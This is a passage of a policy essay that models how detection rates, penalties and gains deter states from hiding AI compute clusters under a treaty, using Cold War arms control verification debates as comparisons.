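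The paper concludes that inspectors could find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. If a government did try, inspectors could not rule out even a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Suppose, for illustration, that a state can build a small, medium or large cluster and faces a penalty of 10 if exposed, whatever the cluster's size.

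| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 15% | 50% | 90% |
| Lower gains | 1 | 8 | 40 |
| Average payoff from cheating | −0.65 | −1 | −5 |
| Higher gains | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| Average payoff from cheating | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |

With the lower gains, hiding a cluster of any size isn't worthwhile, so the state complies. With the higher gains, hiding a cluster of any size is worthwhile, and the medium one is the best choice. The small cluster is hard to find but achieves little, while the large one would achieve the most but would probably be found.

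A verification regime has to deter cheating at the most attractive cluster size, which need not be the largest or the smallest. Baker and colleagues' rule is that a cheat takes the route on which inspectors are least likely to catch it, unless practical considerations such as cost make a riskier route worthwhile. A larger cluster can also justify the risk, because it offers a larger gain.

Improving detection of one cluster size may only move the violation to another. If inspectors raised detection of medium clusters from 50% to 70%, a medium cluster would be worth −1 to the state, and it would build a large one instead. If the rival loses whatever a successful cheat gains, its expected loss would still be 10, because a 10% chance of losing 100 would replace a 50% chance of losing 20. To deter all three sizes, inspectors would need detection probabilities above 17% for small clusters, 67%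 for medium ones and 91% for large ones.

The cluster size that needs the most attention can also change. With the lower gains, cheating with the small cluster comes closest to being worthwhile. But if all the gains rose by the same proportion, cheating with the medium cluster would become worthwhile first, after a rise of only 25%. If complying states made no progress and the gains grew threefold a year, as fast as algorithms improve, that would take less than three months.

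### Which change helps most

Negotiators can try to find more violations, respond sooner, strengthen the penalty or reduce what a secret lead is worth. To compare these options, suppose a project using the medium cluster with the higher gains takes 24 months and governments need six months to respond, so only discoveries in the first 18 months would come in time.

| Lever | A 10% improvement | Payoff from cheating falls from 5 to | Level that would deter by itself |
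|---|---|---|---|
| More detection | 50% to 55% | 3.5 | Above 67% |
| Smaller gain | 20 to 18 | 4.0 | Below 10 |
| Stronger penalty | 10 to 11 | 4.5 | Above 20 |
| Faster response | 6 months to 5.4 | 4.7 | None |

Improving detection deters cheating most, because catching a violation both removes the gain and brings the penalty. Whether it helps more to raise the penalty or reduce the gain depends on the detection rate, since a state incurs the penalty only if inspectors catch it and otherwise keeps the gain. At 90% detection, adding one unit to the penalty deters nine times as much as taking one unit off the gain. At 15%, taking one unit off the gain deters almost six times as much as adding one to the penalty. For clusters that inspectors will probably miss, reducing the value of a secret lead therefore deters more than raising the penalty.

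Equal percentage increases in detection and in the expected penalty may not be equally hard to achieve. Adding an independent layer that caught a third of the remaining violations would raise detection from 50% to 67%. Governments might double the expected penalty without new sanctions, by making their response automatic, if the cheat had seen only a 50% chance that they would carry out their threat.

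A faster response helps least here, because even an instant one would raise the chance of detection only to 60%. It could help more to use old sales records to search for the project before it reached its present starting point, which might extend the useful period from 18 months to 29. That would deter the state even if the monthly chance of detection stayed the same.

Speed matters more when the useful period is already short. In the main example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the agreement ends at month 19 if development can restart without delay, and each month of delay makes it end about four months earlier. In a version where the follower has to match the leader's safety research, cooperation is safer and so more valuable, and the agreement lasts until about month 25.

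Designers can also compare whole agreements by how much a state would gain from cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests choosing the version that least increases the first defector's chance of winning the race. This would favour an agreement whose honest members could catch up quickly.

### Adequate and effective verification

*The politics of verification*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in the 1980s, describes the standards Cold War governments used to decide how much undetected cheating they could tolerate. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations considered verification "adequate" if US intelligence would detect any militarily significant Soviet cheating in time for an effective response. The US arms control agency listed four considerations: how hostile the parties were, how much risk a violation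 posed, how easily the other side could respond, and what political benefits the treaty offered.

The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification instead, with timely detection of threats and rules that would leave fewer ambiguous situations. SIPRI regards the change in wording as largely symbolic, since officials still had to decide how much doubt to accept.

Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, defended the earlier standard by describing a "double bind", in which any cheating large enough to matter would be detected in time and any cheating small enough to hide would not matter. This argument fits the lower gains in the cluster example. It does not fit the higher gains, because the medium cluster is then large enough to matter and still has a 50% chance of staying hidden.

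Brown could also rely on the size of the existing arsenals, since a few extra warheads changed little when each side had thousands. The same may not be true of compute. A hidden cluster with 0.25% of the world's AI compute would be insignificant if a state's influence depended on its share of the total, but it could be very significant if everyone else had paused and its owner could use it to overtake them.

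Some US officials rejected the test of military significance. They wanted to pursue small violations too, because tolerating them might weaken Washington's credibility when a large one occurred. The most suspicious critics said the United States had never found anything the Soviets had successfully hidden. SIPRI points out that this is true by definition. No verification system could satisfy these critics, because no search can prove that nothing remains hidden. SIPRI prefers the test of military significance, which seems right for compute as long as inspectors add up the computing power of small clusters that may be working together.

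Even a sensible allowance for cheating can be hard to defend in public. One proposal for ending the production of nuclear explosives would have accepted monitoring that might miss 1% of the US stockpile each year, enough material for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown expected that a president who called this adequate would end up on the front page of the *New York Times*. A compute treaty would have the same problem. The AI Futures Project's upper estimate of what China could hide is only 1.4% of the world's AI compute, but that is 2.8 million chips.

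Governments may therefore demand more than deterrence, which could be expensive. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, an attempt has a 68% chance of success at the deterrence threshold, and cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring. The most monitoring that both countries would be willing to pay for is less than twice the deterrent amount, and it would have about a 49% chance of detecting an attempt.

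### Three inspections or seven

The best-known argument over how much verification is enough concerned underground nuclear tests, which seismographs could not always tell from earthquakes. The United States at first wanted the right to inspect any unidentified tremor. It later asked for 20 inspections a year, then eight, then seven, and SIPRI reports that the United States had an undisclosed fallback of six. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Khrushchev dropped the Soviet Union's absolute opposition to inspections in a letter of 19 December 1962, but he would not accept more than two or three.

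Washington insisted that the number of inspections was a technical question, while Moscow called it political. Better seismology explains part of the American retreat, but Kennedy administration officials with access to the same science still disagreed about how many inspections were necessary, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. A growing number of American experts thought three would deter violations. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in June 1963 that a comprehensive ban without adequate on-site verification would be incompatible with national security, according to the State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*.

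The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, so a compromise of five inspections would not have settled the dispute. After both sides signed the treaty, which did not cover underground tests, the Soviet Union withdrew its offer of inspections.

The earlier example of ten unexplained tremors a year shows the assumptions behind the numbers. Suppose one of the tremors is a secret test, and that inspecting a test always detects it.

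| Inspections a year | Detection probability | Largest gain they deter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 0.43 times the penalty |
| 6 | 60% | 1.5 times the penalty |
| 7 | 70% | 2.3 times the penalty |

Someone who cared only about deterrence would accept three inspections if a secret test was worth less to Moscow than about two-fifths of what it would lose if caught. They would have reason to insist on seven only if the test might be worth more than that. Seismology can improve the figures in the detection column, but it cannot measure how much Moscow wanted to test or feared being caught.

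The political scientist Nancy Gallagher, in *The Politics of Verification*, examined test ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. As Daley summarises the argument, science limits the plausible answers to how much verification is enough, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk they can tolerate, and they use uncertainty strategically. For example, a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, though nobody knew how practical this would be. Opponents of a ban emphasised the assumptions that made this easy, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be to carry out and what would happen to a state that was caught.

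Critics of a compute treaty could make the same argument about a cluster powered by a naval reactor. Engineers couldn't rule it out, and the critics wouldn't need to show that any government would build one. In the United States, treaties also need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so a sceptical minority can set the standard for verification and might block a treaty that would deter China from cheating.

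Under Gallagher's argument, the choice of how much verification is enough can still be a reasoned one. Tests can measure how often inspectors find a concealed cluster and how often they raise false alarms. Politicians then have to judge the gain from cheating, the penalty for being caught and the risk they will accept. Asking for those judgements separately would make it harder for opponents of the treaty to present their opposition as a problem with the sensors.

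### Governments that don't calculate

SIPRI points out that states are not single actors, since their policies come out of internal debate and compromise. This matters when the people who choose to cheat would escape most of the penalty. In the running example, the state has a threshold of 60%. If the security agency behind the project valued it just as highly but would bear only a quarter of the penalty, the agency's threshold would be 86%. Trade sanctions may do little to deter such an agency, but a threat to its budget or its leaders' careers might.

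Internal divisions can also prevent cheating. If three officials had to approve a hidden cluster and each had an independent 50% chance of agreeing, the project would go ahead only one time in eight.

The inspecting government is divided too. SIPRI cites a National Security Council staff member who had to project how many nuclear submarines the Soviet Union could build and make sure that Soviet proposals in the SALT I negotiations fell in the middle of the projected range. If inspectors found 80% of violations but their government suppressed a quarter of the findings to protect other deals, only 60% of violations would lead to a response.

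Leaders may also misjudge the chance of detection, and deterrence depends on what they believe. A leader who needs at least a 60% chance of detection to be deterred will cheat if he believes the chance is 50%, even if it is really 70%. Suppose leaders' estimates are correct on average but vary around the true figure with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Inspectors would then need a true detection probability of about 79% to have a 90% chance of deterring that leader.

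Publishing the results of tests could reduce such mistakes. Paul Warnke, who negotiated SALT II for the United States, suspected that American monitoring was better than Moscow thought and that the Soviets would worry more about cheating if they knew. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, expects governments to recognise a weak system as weak, because experts examine important systems closely. This is plausible for equipment that both sides have tested, but much less so for spies and secret satellites. Publication may not persuade everyone, since SIPRI warns that people and states tend to use evidence to reinforce what they already think.

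### What the models can rank

Nobody can measure *G* or *P*, and this is the hardest objection to answer. SIPRI called game theory "hopelessly inadequate" for real verification problems because of the simplifications it needs. *Agreements Have a Clock* concedes that no evidence guides the values it gives to survival and strategic control. So no model can show that, say, a 60% chance of detection would deter China or the United States.

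Models can still be used to compare options, sometimes without payoff numbers. If one regime detects clusters of every size more often than another, with the same false alarms and costs, it deters better however much cheaters stand to gain. Other comparisons depend on a single uncertain value. Suppose negotiators can make only one of two improvements to the regime in the cluster example, where the penalty is 10.

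| | Small | Medium | Large | Best payoff from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for small clusters | 40% | 50% | 90% | 5 |
| Search for larger clusters | 15% | 70% | 92% | 0.2 |

With the higher gains of 2, 20 and 100, searching for larger clusters is clearly better. But if a small cluster were worth 10 instead of 2, the best payoff from cheating would be 7 under the plan that searches for larger clusters and stay at 5 under the other. The ranking reverses once a small cluster is worth more than about 7.6. Negotiators can't measure that value exactly, but they know their choice depends on it, so they can ask what a small cluster could achieve.

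This defence fails when the uncertainty spans the crossover. If informed advisers put the value of a small cluster anywhere from 1 to 50, negotiators can use the model to identify the disagreement but not to help settle it. The same is true of a decisive lead, where one adviser may put the ratio of gain to penalty at 1 and another at 99. Negotiators can then use the model only to look for measures that work under both assumptions, such as preserving chip records.

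A ranking also covers only the violations that somebody thought to include. The IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems that states have widely used. A model of that earlier system could have found the best schedule for visiting every declared reactor without accounting for Iraq's uranium enrichment elsewhere.
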